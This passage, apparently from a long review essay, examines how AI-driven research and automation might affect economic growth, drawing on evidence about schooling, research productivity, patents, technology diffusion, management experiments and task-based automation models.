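In the last case, growth falls to about 6 per cent after five years and 4 per cent after ten. In the model of Young and his colleagues, the effect would be as large as in Romer's if the number of products stayed tied to the human population, and smaller if AI researchers also created many new product lines to work on. Lucas's model doesn't include researchers, but an AI tutor that made learning 50 per cent more effective would permanently raise growth from 2 to 3 per cent, provided that learning never had diminishing returns.

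A single tenfold rise may be the wrong case, because firms can keep building AI researchers. Their number can grow faster than the human population for as long as computing capacity does. But spending on computers cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If that spending and output both grew by 8 per cent a year, research effort could grow by 25 per cent a year only if each dollar bought about 16 per cent more research every year, through cheaper computing or better software.

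AI systems that do research could improve their own software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adapts Jones's equation to automated research by writing AI labour as computing power times E, the efficiency with which AI systems use that power. A higher E raises both the productivity of research and the number of researchers that a given set of computers can run. With a fixed amount of computing power, E becomes infinite in finite time if λ + φ is greater than 1, though Ord expects some limit to stop the real process first. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the sum is −1 and growth fades. φ may differ between AI software and the whole economy, so an estimate for one may not hold for the other.

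There is also some dispute over why growth failed to rise with the number of researchers. If ideas became harder to find, adding many more researchers is an obvious remedy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites evidence from American firms that research still yields as many ideas per dollar as before, and suggests that ideas spreading more slowly between firms may be among the causes instead. In that case, AI researchers could produce many more ideas without a matching rise in growth.

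Romer and Jones both assume that the economy uses every new idea as soon as someone has it. Nelson and Phelps's formula gives a rough idea of the effect of a delay. If AI suddenly raised growth of the best known technology from 2 to 8 per cent a year while c stayed at 0.04, technology in use would be growing at just under 4 per cent a year after five years and about 5 per cent after ten. Its growth would eventually approach 8 per cent, because a wider gap leaves more to adopt, but its level would settle at one third of the best known level instead of two-thirds. If adoption also became twice as fast, it would settle at half.

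## What more schooling and more researchers did for growth, 1994–2026

Two large increases in human brainpower are the best available test of how well these models describe real economies. Schooling spread across most of the world after 1960, and rich countries multiplied their spending on research. Both increases took decades and coincided with many other changes, so their effects are hard to isolate.

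### Years of schooling

According to Education Next's *Barren Land*, the median country's primary enrolment rate rose from 80 per cent in 1960 to 99 per cent in 1990, and Nepal's rose from 10 per cent to 80 per cent. If schooling adds to production much as extra workers do, countries where schooling expanded faster should have grown faster, other things being equal.

Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, looked for this pattern in 78 countries between 1965 and 1985. They used regression to estimate how output growth varied with each input, holding the others constant. An extra 1 per cent of capital went with about half a per cent more output. An extra 1 per cent of schooling went with 0.06 per cent less output, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The result was much the same when they used another set of schooling data or literacy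 rates, or left out the African, Latin American or oil-exporting countries.

Benhabib and Spiegel then tested Nelson and Phelps's idea that educated people help a country adopt new technology. If so, growth should depend on how much schooling workers have rather than on how fast schooling is rising, and they found that it did after allowing for each country's initial income. They estimated that a country with twice as much schooling as another ended the 20 years with about 9 per cent more output, or 0.4 percentage points more growth a year, given the same starting income and the same growth in capital and labour. More schooling also went with faster investment. In the poorest third of countries, schooling seemed to work by helping them catch up faster with the technological leader, and in the richest third, less certainly, by helping them develop their own technology.

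The schooling figures are a weak point. Direct measurements of workers' schooling in the mid-1970s existed for only 42 countries, and the rest of the data came from extrapolating the relationship between those measurements and past enrolment. Errors in the extrapolated figures distort estimates of changes more than estimates of levels, which could explain part of the contrast between the two results. The result for levels also lost statistical significance when Benhabib and Spiegel added a measure of income distribution or of political instability, though each addition reduced the number of countries.

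Measuring schooling growth in percentages causes another problem. In the data, average schooling in Chad rose from 0.15 years to 1.8, a twelvefold increase, while in the United States it rose from 9.8 years to 12.1, or by 23 per cent. The regression therefore predicts a far larger boost to output in Chad. If each year of school instead makes a worker about 10 per cent more productive, the extra schooling raised workers' productivity by 17 per cent in Chad and 24 per cent in the United States.

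In *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, Pritchett (2001) valued schooling by the extra wages it brings. He found no association across countries between growth in this educational capital and growth in output per worker. He did find a strong negative association with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because TFP growth is the output growth left after subtracting the estimated contributions of inputs, including schooling. If wages imply that more schooling should have added half a percentage point a year to growth, but output did not respond, measured TFP growth is half a point lower.

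This is puzzling because educated people earn more than uneducated ones nearly everywhere. Pritchett offers three explanations and thinks their importance varies between countries. Schools may have been so bad that pupils learned little. The supply of educated workers may have grown faster than demand, which would have reduced the value of each extra year of schooling. Or graduates may have gone into jobs that paid well but added nothing to output, such as posts in a bloated or corrupt bureaucracy. The last two explanations could also apply to AI, since cheap cognitive work raises output only if it is put to productive use.

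### What pupils learn

Years in school are a poor measure of skill if students learn far more in a year in one country than in another. In *Do better schools lead to more growth?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) instead measured skill by scores on international mathematics and science tests. In a sample of 50 countries, initial income and years of schooling together explained about a quarter of the differences in growth between 1960 and 2000. Adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters, and years of schooling no longer had any clear effect. A country that scored one standard deviation higher, or 100 points on the PISA tests for 15-year-olds, grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make it 2.2 times as rich as an otherwise similar country.

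Hanushek and Woessmann averaged tests from 1964 to 2003, but someone who took a test at 14 in 1995 could hardly have affected growth before 2000. They assumed that countries' relative scores change slowly, so that recent pupils' scores can represent those of older workers. *A new global policy regime founded on invalid statistics?* (Komatsu and Rappleye, 2017) compared scores with growth in later years, when the pupils would have been at work, and found a much weaker relationship. That test has limits, because the later period was shorter and included the financial crisis of 2008. But a relationship that holds in one period and mostly disappears in the next is a weak basis for forecasts. East Asian economies combined high scores with exceptional growth before 2000, and something else may have caused that growth.

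More data of this kind would not settle what causes what. Governments of growing economies can afford better schools, and young people have more reason to study when they expect good jobs. An effective government may improve both schools and the economy. With only 50 to 80 countries, researchers can't control for all of this at once.

Hanushek and Woessmann tried to get around the problem by studying immigrants in the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in their home country earned more if that country's test scores were high, but the scores made no difference for immigrants from the same countries who had gone to school in America. This is good evidence that better schools raise individual earnings, but it doesn't establish that they raise a country's growth rate by 2 percentage points.

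*Human Capital and Macroeconomic Development*, Rossi's review of this research, lists three ways skill could raise output: directly, by encouraging investment in other inputs, and by helping people adopt new technology. The cross-country studies fit the last two at least as well as the first. This matters for AI because the direct effect of more cognitive work is immediate, while investment and adoption take years.

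### Ability and pay at the top

AI may eventually exceed the best human thinkers rather than just add more average ones, so it also matters whether extra ability is still valuable at high levels. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Higher earners had higher average scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

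The study's finding that average ability levels off among the highest earners does not show that ability stops paying off beyond a certain point. The study measured the average ability of people at each wage, not the average wage of people at each level of ability. Suppose every extra point of ability raises wages by the same percentage, but luck or family connections occasionally multiply someone's wage by ten. The highest earners will then mostly be lucky people of fairly high ability, and average ability will level off at the top even though an extra point still raises wages by the same percentage. The finding is strong evidence that top pay depends heavily on things other than ability, but much weaker evidence of what a more able person would add.

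Pay is a poor guide to the value of ideas, because ideas are nonrival and most of their value goes to people who never pay the inventor. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If that is roughly right, an extra $1 million in profit from a discovery comes with $49 million in benefits to everyone else. High pay can also overstate what someone contributes, for instance when a trader profits by acting on news a second before others do. It therefore makes more sense to judge research by what researchers discover and how the economy responds.

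### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, extended Jones's earlier comparison of research and growth to particular products, industries and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so they calculated productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Research productivity stays constant in Romer's original model, but they found it falling almost everywhere they looked.

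Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes their interpretation, gives their figures for agriculture. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

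In terms of the idea production function, Moore's law is a mild case of ideas getting harder to find, though it sounds like an extreme one. Chip density rose by a factor of about 3 million, while the research needed for each further doubling rose by a factor of only 18. Crop yields less than doubled. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), the figures imply the following values of φ, the exponent that describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones.

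| Field | Total improvement | Rise in research effort | Effort for the same percentage gain after one doubling | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 3 million times | 18 times | 1.14 times as much | 0.8 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009, lowest rise in research | 1.8 times | 6 times | 8 times as much | −2 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009, highest rise in research | 1.8 times | 24 times | 40 times as much | −4.3 |

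These values depend on what one measures. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful, so measuring usefulness instead would give a lower φ for chips.

One reason research might get harder is that, as knowledge grows, people have to learn more before they reach the frontier, and each person covers less of it. The economist Benjamin Jones provided direct evidence for this in 2009, when he found that inventors were making their first invention at a later age and working in larger teams. An AI system that has already learned a field's literature in training would avoid much of this problem, and developers can copy it without training it again.

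But Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by their results. If plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers stopped buying them, yields would stall and research would appear to have become less productive. Their figures can't show whether the problem is a shortage of new ideas or an obstacle after discovery, such as slow adoption.

### Patents and growth in American firms

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to census records of nearly all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. In their data, real research spending rose almost threefold, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

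Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. When they looked only at publicly listed companies, they found a decline, as earlier researchers had. Listed companies account for a shrinking share of patents, as do manufacturers, whose share fell from over 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s.

A rising number of patents would mean little if the patents had become trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, which are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell, but ended higher than they started.

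A 10 per cent rise in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period and more than 4.5 per cent more at the end. Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms in general were producing fewer patents, citations or breakthroughs than their research and other inputs would predict. Only two of 18 such tests found a statistically significant long-run decline, but one of those two was the most obvious comparison, patents granted against research spending.

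The link between patents and growth also persisted. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the growth common to all patenting firms, regardless of their own patents, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out, but they do not test this.

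Some of the apparent conflict with Bloom and colleagues arises because they measure percentage growth per researcher, while Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar. In Jones's model with φ at zero, new ideas per researcher stay constant while percentage growth per researcher falls. Steady patents per dollar therefore count against strongly negative values of φ, such as those for crops, but they don't support Romer's model, in which new ideas per researcher should rise as fast as the stock of ideas.

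Whether steady patents per researcher mean that research is as productive as ever depends on how much each patent is worth. They do if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, but if each adds a fixed amount, its percentage effect shrinks as productivity rises. The stable link between patents and sales growth suggests that patents haven't lost their value to the firms that own them, but a firm's sales can also grow at a competitor's expense. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found sharply higher returns to research in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, along with faster obsolescence and stronger rivalry between technologies. Each firm could then gain as much as before from its own inventions while losing more to those of other firms, and the economy as a whole would grow no faster.

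Patents also miss trade secrets and other unpatented ideas. The estimates do not establish cause, since a firm with good prospects may spend more on research, patent more and sell more. Even so, Fort and colleagues have good evidence that the output of corporate research has not been declining, and Bloom and colleagues have equally good evidence that the economy gets less growth per researcher than it used to. It remains unclear how much of that loss occurs during research and how much afterwards.

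### A large supply of AI researchers

Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that if ideas naturally get harder to find, avoiding stagnation depends on a growing population or something equivalent. AI could be that equivalent, but it would speed up growth most in fields where earlier progress has made further progress only slightly harder. With the values of φ above, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually raise crop yields 54 to 115 per cent above their previous path. The same formula gives a gain of more than 100,000 times for chip density, though physical limits would prevent this.

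All of this assumes that AI can replace everything that goes into research. Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, such as equipment and materials, which grew much faster than the number of researchers. Some of the growth that seems to come from adding researchers may therefore have come from giving them better laboratories. If researchers and equipment each make up half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, ten times as many researchers with the same equipment produce only 1.8 times as much research. A lack of equipment would limit research less in mathematics or software, where experiments need little besides computers.

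If the problem is instead in turning ideas into growth, AI researchers would add less to the economy. Using their more cautious estimates, which hold employment constant, Fort and colleagues calculate that firms' own patents accounted for about 2 percentage points of sales growth in the five years to 2017, or 0.4 points a year. Tripling the growth of patent stocks would at first add another 0.8 points a year, which is a substantial gain but far from explosive growth.

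This calculation leaves out benefits to other firms, which could be much larger. Fort and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude as a technology that raises productivity in many industries at once. Such gains would appear in the growth common to all firms rather than in the effect of a firm's own patents. Common growth is the part that has been falling, so a large supply of AI researchers would do most for the economy if AI also helped ideas spread between firms.

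## Why known techniques go unused, 1987–2020

Most new techniques take decades to reach most countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, tracked 15 technologies in transport, communications, medicine, steelmaking and electricity across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records seldom show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first, because each new version adds a lot to the few already in service, and then settles to a steadier pace. If growth is still slowing in one country when it has steadied in another, the technology probably arrived later in the first. They calculate that differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies account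 for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person. But their model assumes that a country's income has no effect on how soon it adopts a technology. If poverty causes some of the delay, faster adoption would narrow the income gap by less than they calculate.

If the best known technology improves by 2 per cent a year, a country that is 45 years behind is at 41 per cent of the best level, and one that is 15 years behind is at 74 per cent. Cutting the delay in adoption from 45 years to 15 would therefore produce a one-time rise in income of about 80 per cent.

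Adoption delays have become shorter. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 117 years for mechanical cotton spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Some of this decline is an artefact of the data. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show a delay of more than 14 years for 4G mobile networks, which launched in 2009, and the averages exclude countries that still lack a technology.

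Once a technology has arrived, people may still make little use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) finds that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as rich ones on average, and cars about a quarter as intensively. Mobile networks are the exception, with developing countries level or ahead, but the data for these count people living within range of a signal, which is little evidence of how they use it.

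### The same machines in different mills

Cotton textiles allow a closer comparison, because in 1910 mills across the world used much the same machinery, most of it built in Lancashire. Many also had British managers, who ran 27 of Bombay's 55 mills in 1895. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) compares the mills using reports by American trade officials. Clark measured the machinery each worker tended in "loom-equivalents", which count a loom as 1 and a spindle as about a hundredth.

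| Country or region | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Profit rate if workers tended as many machines as in England | Profit rate at actual machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | −8.9% | 0.9% |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Russia | $2.40 | 1.10 | 10.3% | 3.8% |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
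| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 22.1% | 15.5% |

The profit rates are Clark's calculations of what each country's mills would have earned selling in the same market. Britain had 81 per cent of net world exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911, even though wages in Chinese mills were a ninth of England's. Low wages gave most countries no advantage because their mills employed so many more people per machine.

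Clark tested the obvious explanations. Cheap labour justifies putting more workers on a machine only if the machine then produces more, and in 1910 machines in low-wage countries generally produced no more per hour than British ones. Even if Chinese machines had produced 15 per cent more, that would have justified only about a seventh of China's extra workers. Inexperience explained at most 8 per cent of the gap between China and New England. Few of the jobs required reading. Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians made up 28 per cent of the workers in the northern American mills, though mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many people per machine.

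The immigrants are Clark's best evidence, since they suggest that the obstacle lay in the place rather than the person. In several countries, managers told visitors that workers could tend more machines but refused to. Some workers in Bombay said that doing so would be unfair when so many others had no job, and an attempt to assign each worker more machines led to a great strike there in 1928. Clark attributed the gap to the local environment but admitted that he could not tell from his sources which aspect of it mattered. He reached this conclusion by eliminating alternatives, so it depends on his having considered all of them. Still, these mills had the machines, the operating manuals and often experienced managers, so it is hard to see how more technical knowledge would have closed a sixfold gap.

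### Old factories and new motors

Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric power had once looked equally disappointing. American manufacturers were near the technological frontier, but they were slow to benefit from electricity. In 1900, about two decades after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories (David, quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

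A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners kept the shafts and replaced the engine with a large electric motor, or used one motor for each group of machines. The large gains came later, when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Builders could then leave out the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Owners could also make changes in one department without stopping the whole factory.

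David thought factories were slow to switch to electricity mainly because the old steam-powered ones still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100 a day to run, while an electric one costs $85 a day to run plus $20 a day for the building and equipment. If a new steam factory would also cost $20 a day to build, someone who needs a new factory would spend less with electricity, at $105 a day instead of $120. But an owner who already has a steam factory saves $5 a day by keeping it.

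David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what happened when firms finally rebuilt their factories. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. TFP in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common, such as electricity. Changes in the labour market were another possible cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages had risen by 50 to 70 per cent, which encouraged firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Power had also become cheaper, partly because new regional utilities had escaped regulation by town governments.

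Some of the delay came from a shortage of knowledge. Engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory, and it took time to build up a profession of experienced architects and electrical engineers. AI could plausibly speed up this sort of work. It could also make old equipment obsolete sooner by improving the alternative. In the example above, the owner should replace the steam factory at once if better design brings the electric one's running cost below $80 a day.

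### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganising a business takes time and money, and national accounts record little of it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this omission distorts measured productivity. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, even though the firm is also producing a valuable new design. When the ten return and output reaches 105, statisticians record a 17 per cent rise from the low point, without having counted the investment that produced it.

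Measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, tracing a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for uncounted investment related to computers and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. Nobody observes this investment, so they had to infer its size. Someone who expects a new technology to succeed can also read a disappointing figure as the bottom of the J, and only a later rise in productivity can show that the money was invested rather than wasted.

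The early loss in productivity is sometimes real. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to study factories in 2017 and 2021, and found that adopting industrial AI lowered productivity at first. Unfinished goods piled up, and firms bought robots and shed workers, which suggests that disruption, as well as mismeasurement, contributed to the loss. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. The AI was mostly for running production processes, and the data predate the spread of systems such as ChatGPT, which a worker can start using without changing the factory.

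### Advice and incentives in two experiments

Experiments can separate missing knowledge from other obstacles more easily than historical comparisons can, because researchers can give some firms the knowledge and see what changes. Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues ran such an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai (formerly Bombay), reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They paid an international consulting firm to work in 14 randomly chosen plants, where the consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers fix them. Six other plants received only the diagnosis.

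The consultants recommended 38 standard practices, such as maintaining machines on a schedule, recording defects by type, labelling yarn stocks and meeting daily to discuss problems. Before the experiment, the plants followed about a quarter of them. The share rose by 38 percentage points in the plants that received help and by 12 points in those that received only the diagnosis. Within a year, productivity in the helped plants rose by 17 per cent relative to the others. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues estimate that this added more than $300,000 to a plant's annual profit, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices.

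A lack of advice was part of the problem. Owners often had not heard of a practice, or thought it would not be profitable because their quality was no worse than their neighbours'. An AI adviser could provide the information to correct such beliefs for far less than $250,000. But the plants that got only a diagnosis changed much less than those where consultants stayed to help, and the extra months included persuasion, training and supervision as well as information. Offering good advice also does not ensure that firms will accept it. Only 17 of the 66 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part, even though the help was free.

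*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that about eight years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, usually because a manager had left or the owners had no time. But the plants that had received help were still clearly better managed than the others, and their firms had copied many of the practices to their other plants. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that knowledge, managers' time and managers' attention were all scarce. It covered only 20 plants, too few to measure precisely how much each shortage contributed.

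In Pakistan, a better technique failed to spread for a different reason. Football makers in the city of Sialkot cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather, and the pentagons leave a lot of waste between them. David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues designed a cutting die that fits the pentagons closer together, using a pattern that mathematicians had described in 1990, and wrote about it in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017). The die cost about $30 and reduced production costs by about 1 per cent, a useful saving in an industry with profit margins of around 8 per cent.

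The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed them how to use it. Fifteen months later, only a few were using it. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, so cutters lost pay while they were slowed down by learning the new die, and the owner got all the savings. Some cutters told the owner that the die did not work. One of the larger firms that adopted it paid its cutters a guaranteed monthly salary.

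To test this explanation, the researchers returned to a random half of these firms and offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's pay if they could show the owner that the die worked. Significantly more of these firms then adopted it. The number of firms was small, but the design isolates the cause unusually well because the offer gave the owners no new technical instructions. The owners had lacked honest information from their workers, who had a reason to withhold it. A more intelligent outside adviser might have recommended changing how the cutters were paid, but could not have made the change for the owner. The World Bank's *Making AI work* mentions similar resistance from veteran employees when a Colombian bank introduced AI tools.

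### Finding the binding constraint

Since the obstacle differs so much from case to case, a reformer needs a way to find it. Growth diagnostics, the procedure that Hausmann and colleagues proposed for this, starts from the condition under which someone will invest:

expected return × (1 − share of the return the investor expects to lose) > cost of finance

If investment is low, something must be wrong with one of the three terms, and prices and behaviour help to show which. Where finance is the constraint, interest rates are high and investment rises whenever borrowing gets easier. Where returns are poor, banks have money to lend but few firms want it. Where investors cannot keep what they earn, there should be high taxes, theft, corruption or unpaid bills. The investigator then looks for the cause of the problem, recommends easing it and starts again, because another constraint will then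 be the most binding.

Hausmann and his co-authors compared Brazil and El Salvador. Brazil had plenty of profitable projects but extremely high interest rates, so they concluded that finance held it back. El Salvador had cheap credit and had carried out many of the recommended reforms, but its firms invested little. The economists thought the country lacked ideas for new products that would sell. Knowledge can therefore be the binding constraint, even in a fairly poor country. But the method depends on judgement, and it works less well when several obstacles are strong complements, because easing any one achieves little.

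The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the water utility of Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital. Fukuyama also uses urban water to argue that a lack of knowledge is often not the problem. Asit Biswas and Cecilia Tortajada (2010) describe the utility's reform in *Water Supply of Phnom Penh*. In 1993, after years of war and neglect, the utility served about a quarter of residents, for around ten hours a day. It lost 72 per cent of its water to leaks and illegal connections, and collected only 48 per cent of what it billed. Customers therefore paid for about 13 of every 100 litres it supplied.

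Households without a connection paid private sellers much more for water, so demand was not the problem. The utility was short of money, but a bigger treatment plant would have earned income on only 13 per cent of its output. Engineers already knew how to meter customers and find leaks. In growth diagnostics, the problem would therefore be that the utility could not keep the returns on its investment.

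Ek Sonn Chan, who became director in 1993, had staff survey every customer and install meters. He rewarded good work, punished staff who took bribes, and cut off people who did not pay, including powerful ones. By his own account, a general once put a gun to his head over a meter. In 1996 the government gave the utility control of its finances and staffing, and later approved higher prices. By 2008 the utility lost only about 6 per cent of its water, collected almost every bill and supplied about 90 per cent of residents around the clock.

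| Change from the 1993 position | Litres paid for out of every 100 supplied |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Collect every bill, losses unchanged | 28 |
| Cut losses to 6 per cent, collection unchanged | 45 |
| Both | 94 |

Reducing losses required the technical skill to repair pipes, and foreign donors provided training as well as money. But removing illegal connections and collecting payment from generals took political authority. Once the utility was earning money from its water, new plants and pipes became worth building, and it could repay loans for them. This is one success, examined with hindsight, and the country was also becoming more peaceful at the time. It shows that knowledge, money and political backing can multiply each other's effects, but it does not show how often political backing is the scarcest of the three.

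### Copying and inventing

Phnom Penh's engineers could rely on existing techniques. A country far behind the technological frontier can grow for decades by copying, whereas a country at the frontier needs new ideas to keep growing. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan's rise from the late nineteenth century, and that of the East Asian "Tiger" economies after 1950, coincided with much shorter delays in adopting technologies. If a country goes from 20 to 60 per cent of frontier income in 40 years while the frontier grows by 2 per cent a year, its income grows by 4.8 per cent a year. As in Nelson and Phelps's model, its growth falls back towards the frontier's rate as the gap closes.

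AI that only helped people adopt existing methods could do more for growth in India than in the United States, if lack of know-how is what keeps those methods from spreading. AI that made discoveries would matter most in the most technologically advanced countries, and poorer countries would benefit later.

Rich countries also have many firms far from the frontier. The Economic Innovation Group cites research showing that the most productive American firms have been pulling further ahead of the rest. Suppose that half of an economy's output comes from firms half as productive as the leaders, and that over ten years they close half of that gap. Total output would rise by 25 per cent without any new inventions, adding about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth over the decade. After that, further growth would again depend on progress by the leaders.

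## Growth models with automated work, 1993–2021

If a firm speeds up most of its work, the remaining tasks may limit how fast it can produce. Economists who model automation have built on two older versions of this idea, William Baumol's work on industries that improve slowly and Michael Kremer's work on tasks that someone does badly.

### Slow tasks and badly done tasks

Baumol pointed out in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones, including many services, tend to expand. Economists call this the cost disease because the slow-improving industries also become relatively expensive. Their wages have to keep up with those in the rest of the economy, though each worker produces little more than before.

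Suppose 50 workers make clothes, 50 care for the sick, and people always want the two in equal amounts. If clothes workers become ten times as productive, about nine can make enough clothes to match the care provided by the other 91, and output of both rises by 82 per cent. Even if clothes needed no labour, all 100 workers would be providing care, so output could only double. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as carers became more productive.

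The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between products. If σ is above 1, people shift their spending towards whatever is getting cheaper, and growth speeds up. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) examines whether American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services has shifted this way since 1929. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol's argument implies, though information technology as a group gained. Overall, the changes in spending shares lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

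Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task, multiplied together, so ten tasks each done at 90 per cent quality yield 35 per cent of the potential value. If AI does nine of them perfectly, the value rises to 90 per cent. Perfecting the tenth task would have added 4 percentage points before and now adds 10, so good human work on that task is worth more than it was. But if the person doing it works at 10 per cent quality, the product cannot be worth more than 10 per cent of its potential, and hiring a second careless worker would not raise that limit.

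In 2011 Charles Jones used weak links of this sort to explain why some countries are so poor. A textile maker needs fibre, machines, electricity and transport, and a serious failure in any of them reduces its output. Other firms use its cloth as an input, so their output falls too. If firms spend half of their revenue on one another's products, a 1 per cent loss of productivity everywhere eventually reduces the economy's output by about 2 per cent.

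### Machines take over tasks

In 1998, Joseph Zeira introduced the usual way of putting automation into a growth model. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) presents a simple version, in which production consists of many tasks. At first only people can do a task, but once someone invents a machine for it, firms use whichever is cheaper. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $100,000, and interest and wear come to 10 per cent a year. Firms will buy it where the annual wage is above $10,000 and keep their workers where it is lower. A labour-saving invention may therefore be of no use to a poor country, because wages there are too low.

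If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, total output takes the familiar form Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is now the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If A, total factor productivity, grows at 1.33 per cent a year, output per person grows at 2 per cent a year when machines do a third of tasks and 13 per cent when they do nine-tenths.

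This version of the model doesn't fit history. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, but neither growth nor capital's share of income rose accordingly. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed in 2016 that people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep α steady. Nordhaus doubts that this would continue with superintelligent machines, which could themselves automate tasks faster than new ones appeared.

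Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early attempt to model computers that could do most human jobs. While computers are expensive, firms use them only where they have the largest advantage, and cheaper computing raises wages by making the remaining human work more productive. Once computers can do most jobs, further falls in their price can lower wages, so rising wages early in automation are weak evidence about wages later on. Hanson's contribution was to include both wage effects in one model. Growth could rise tenfold or more, because firms can add machine workers far faster than the human population grows.

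### Steady automation with steady growth

Aghion and his co-authors offered another explanation for the steady record, which combines Zeira's tasks with Baumol's cost disease. They assume that σ between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential. If machines do a fraction m of the tasks, output is

Y = A × [ m^(1/σ) × K^ρ + (1 − m)^(1/σ) × L^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

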